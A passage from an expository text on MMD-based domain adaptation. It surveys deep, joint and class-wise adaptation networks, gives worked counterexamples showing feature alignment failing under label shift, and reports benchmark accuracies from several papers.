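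A year later, Long and colleagues applied the penalty to AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet had already learned to classify ImageNet's photographs, and they adapted it layer by layer:

- **Layers 1 to 3** respond to general patterns that are useful in any domain, so their weights stayed fixed.
- **Layers 4 and 5** are slightly more specialized, and training adjusted them through the classification loss on source images.
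- **Layers 6 to 8** are specific to the original task. Each received its own MMD² penalty, including the last, whose outputs are the class probabilities.

The three penalties shared one weight, λ, and used the estimator that takes each vector only once, which saves time. They combined 33 Gaussian kernels. The kernel weights were repeatedly readjusted to make the difference between domains as detectable as possible, while the network was trained to make it smaller.

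They tested this *deep adaptation network* on Office-31, which has 31 kinds of office object photographed in three domains: Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Average accuracy over six transfers rose from 70.1% to 72.9%. Almost all the gain came from the harder transfers. Amazon to webcam rose from 61.6% to 68.5%, while webcam to SLR stayed at 99.0%. Average accuracy was 71.1% when penalizing only layer 7, 71.3% when penalizing only layer 8, and 71.5% when using a single kernel for all three layers. Standard errors on each transfer were typically 0.2 to 0.7 points, so these variants are hard to rank. Accuracy first rose and then fell as λ increased.

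The *joint adaptation network* of 2017, also by Long and colleagues, compares layers together. Its kernel multiplies the similarity of two images' features by the similarity of their predicted class probabilities. Two images with different predictions get a low similarity, so the penalty mainly compares images that the network assigns to the same class. Training never matches the domains exactly, so this changes which mismatches matter. If the features did have the same distribution in both domains, including the predictions would add nothing, because the network computes them from the features and the pairs of features and predictions would match too.

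Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification*, compare the domains explicitly within each class. Their penalty is

(1/K) Σ_c ‖Σ_i w_ic k(x_i, ·) − Σ_j v_jc k(y_j, ·)‖².

For source images, w_ic divides the weight equally among the members of class c. Target images have no labels, so v_jc is the network's predicted probability that image j belongs to class c, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all target images. An image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes contributes to both, which reduces the error if the more likely class is wrong. The penalty's weight increases gradually from 0 to 1 because early predictions are unreliable.

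The table gives the average accuracies that Zhu and colleagues list. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in four styles, from clip art to photographs, and VisDA-2017 tests transfer from computer-rendered objects to real images.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 76.1% | 46.1% | 49.4% |
| Deep adaptation (2015) | 81.3% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Joint adaptation (2017) | 84.3% | 58.3% | 65.7% |
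| Class-wise alignment (2021) | 88.4% | 67.6% | 75.1% |

All these results use ResNet, a deeper network than AlexNet. Class-wise alignment clearly did best on average, but not for every class. On VisDA-2017, its accuracy on cars was 62.4%, compared with 91.7% without alignment.

### When the features match but the labels do not

In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier fails completely despite perfect alignment. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and are positive if above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and are positive if below 1.5. A classifier that predicts "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on every input in both domains, so C is zero.

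If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains' features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the MMD is zero for any kernel. But the positive examples have features above 0.5 in the source domain and below 0.5 in the target domain, so a classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target input. The two error rates add up to 100% for any classifier, which means the alignment has raised C from 0 to 1.

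Class-wise alignment is the natural remedy, and Zhu and colleagues argue that it limits C. It would detect this failure with true target labels, but not with predicted ones. The classifier labels target features above 0.5 as positive, so the features labeled positive have the same distribution in both domains, as do those labeled negative, and the class-wise penalty is also zero. Zhu and colleagues include a term in their argument for the error of the predicted labels and expect it to fall during training, but in this example it stays at 100%.

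The same problem affects model selection. Long and colleagues choose λ without target labels by checking that the classifier does well on the source domain and that a second classifier cannot tell the domains apart, but the encoder above passes both checks perfectly.

A few target labels can greatly improve accuracy. Under an older Office-31 protocol with fewer source images, deep adaptation without target labels correctly classified 66.0% of webcam images, 6.6 points more than an earlier method with a single-kernel penalty on one layer. Adding three labelled webcam images per category, 93 in all, raised accuracy by another 19.7 points, to 85.7%.

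### Alignment under label shift

Matching the overall feature distributions also does harm when each class looks the same in both domains but its frequency differs. Suppose healthy scans follow N(0, 1) and pneumonia scans N(4, 1) in both domains, with pneumonia in half of the source scans and 20% of the target scans. A threshold of 2 misclassifies 2.3% of scans in either domain, so no alignment is necessary. Yet with σ = 1, MMD² between the domains is 0.3² · 1.07 ≈ 0.097, by the same decomposition as for demographic groups with different base rates.

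A strong penalty will remove this distance. Once the features match, any classifier predicts pneumonia equally often in both domains. If it predicts pneumonia for half of the scans, which is the correct rate for the source, at least 30% of its target predictions are wrong. To match the features in this case, training has to move at least three in eight healthy target scans to where the pneumonia scans are.

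One remedy is to estimate the target's class shares first and weight the source to match. In this example, each pneumonia scan in the source would count 0.4 times and each healthy scan 1.6 times. The weighted source then matches the target, so the penalty has no difference to remove. But real domains often differ in both appearance and class shares. Estimating the shares requires each class to look alike in both domains already, while aligning the domains requires knowing the shares.

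Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, deal with both shifts by correcting the predicted labels. A classifier trained on the source tends to predict the source's common classes too often, and alignment within those predicted classes then reinforces the mistakes. Their method estimates the target shares from confident predictions, computes the ratio M of target share to source share for each class, and multiplies the class's predicted probability by

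1/(1.5 + exp(−√M)).

In the pneumonia example, this raises the probability needed to label a scan as pneumonia from 50% to 53%. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule would raise it to 80%. Sun and colleagues limit the correction to borderline cases because the estimated shares may be wrong. The corrected labels were more reliable than the raw predictions on every task in two imbalanced image benchmarks. Sun and colleagues align the domains with an adversary and class averages, but one could also use the corrected labels in a class-wise MMD.

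### Classes that become harder to tell apart

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, identify a problem that can arise even when alignment uses the right classes. They consider a linear kernel and a single class with n_s source and n_t target members. The squared distance between the class's two means is

((n_s + n_t)/(n_s n_t)) · (V − W),

where V is the total squared deviation of all members from their joint mean, and W is their total squared deviation from their own domain's mean. One way to reduce the distance is to make W larger, which spreads out the class within each domain. Wang and colleagues keep the overall variance of the features fixed, so more spread within classes leaves less distance between them, and the classes overlap.

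For example, suppose one feature separates two classes well, with class means of −2 and 2 in the source and −1 and 3 in the target, and a variance of 1 within each class. A second feature is pure noise with the same distribution everywhere. After both are scaled to a total variance of 1, the squared distance between a class's source and target means is 0.19 for the useful feature and zero for the noise. A method that keeps only the feature with the smaller distance therefore keeps the noise.

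Alignment need not have this effect, because training can also reduce V by moving the two means together. The risk is greatest in the setting that Wang and colleagues study, where the method chooses a linear projection with no classification loss. When a network is also trained to classify the source images, the classification loss favors keeping the useful feature.

They propose two changes. One puts an adjustable weight on W, so the designer can cancel the incentive to spread classes out or even reward compact classes. The other adds a reward for distance between classes. These methods reached average accuracies of 55.2% and 56.2% on ten kinds of object in four image domains, represented by hand-designed features. Adding ordinary terms for class compactness or class separation to the MMD, with a fixed weight of 0.01, gave 53.0% and 53.8%. The new methods had a tuning advantage because Wang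 and colleagues searched a grid for the best weights, which a practitioner without target labels may not be able to find.

A penalty can also be too strong. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, generate data from a label Y and a domain D, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, through three measurements with independent standard normal noise:

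G₁ = Y + noise, G₂ = 2Y + 2D + noise, G₃ = D + noise.

With the heaviest Gaussian MMD penalty, a linear classifier using the learned features predicted the domain no better than chance (50% accuracy), but a second one predicted the label with only 54.2% accuracy. Chevalley and colleagues attribute the loss of label accuracy to a strong correlation between the label and the domain, but the two are independent in their equations.

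G₁, which never contains D, and G₂ − 2G₃, which cancels D exactly, together allow about 75% accuracy on the label while carrying no information about the domain. Perfect invariance therefore did not require the low accuracy, which resulted from how the network was trained. One plausible reason is that discarding nearly everything is an easy way to satisfy a heavy penalty.

### Overall or within classes

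Whether to match domains overall or within classes depends partly on what causes what. Tan and colleagues discuss the case where a hidden factor links the label to the source of the data.

If labels cause inputs, the designer should align feature distributions within each class. For example, pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients, shadows should be more common in its scans, and aligning the hospitals' overall distributions would remove the shadows from the features. Within each class, a feature that reflects only the disease has the same distribution at both hospitals, so aligning within classes would not remove it.

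If inputs cause labels, as when moderators read a comment and decide whether it is hateful, the designer should align the domains overall rather than within classes. Suppose half of the comments on each of two sites contain an insult, so the overall distance for this feature is zero. Moderators on both sites mark every insulting comment as hateful, but those on the stricter site also mark half of the others. Among comments marked as hateful, 67% contain an insult on the stricter site and 100% on the other. Aligning within classes would therefore penalize this feature, even though it does not depend on the site.

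The rule is harder to apply when causes run both ways or when nobody knows how the labels arose. Tan and colleagues recommend drawing the causal diagram before collecting the data, since correcting for an unrecorded factor afterwards is much harder.

### Benchmarks with realistic model selection

Most of the accuracies above come from papers that propose an adaptation method. Tan and colleagues instead compared many existing methods on equal terms. They tried 16 random settings for each method, chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the two sources are 20% and 80% positive in training but 80% and 20% positive in the test data, which reverses the link between source and label.

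| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, within classes | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

MMD alignment was no better than plain training, given standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06. Balancing the labels within each source worked best, either by repeating examples of the rarer label (upsampling) or by discarding examples of the more common one (downsampling). Downsampling performed best even though, with these shares, it discards 60% of the training texts. Tan and colleagues found the same advantage for balancing when the attribute was sex, race or genre rather than source.

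The error bound for groups with different base rates helps explain why overall alignment could do so little. With 20% positive labels in one source and 80% in the other, a classifier on fully aligned features has error rates on the two training sources that sum to at least 60%. The alignment penalty therefore conflicts with fitting the training labels. Balancing removes this conflict by removing the gap in base rates. Matching within classes should also avoid it, but the class-wise adversarial method did no better than plain training.

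These results cover two labels, two sources and one direction of reversal. Still, Tan and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks of generalization to new domains and of subgroup shifts also found only small, inconsistent gains over plain training.

A better pretrained network can matter more than the alignment method. On Office-31, AlexNet with deep adaptation reached 72.9% accuracy, while ResNet-50 without any alignment reached 76.1%. Alignment still helped ResNet-50 but did not require retraining it. Wang and colleagues' first method, a linear projection applied to precomputed ResNet-50 features, averaged 87.7% on Office-31 and 69.5% on Office-Home. Class-wise alignment, which retrains the network, averaged 88.4% and 67.6%.

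Results from Jiao and colleagues' 2026 method, which uses an adversary to align domains, support the same conclusion. The method improved transfer on three image benchmarks, and its results were strongest when the network learned its features from scratch instead of starting from pretrained ones.
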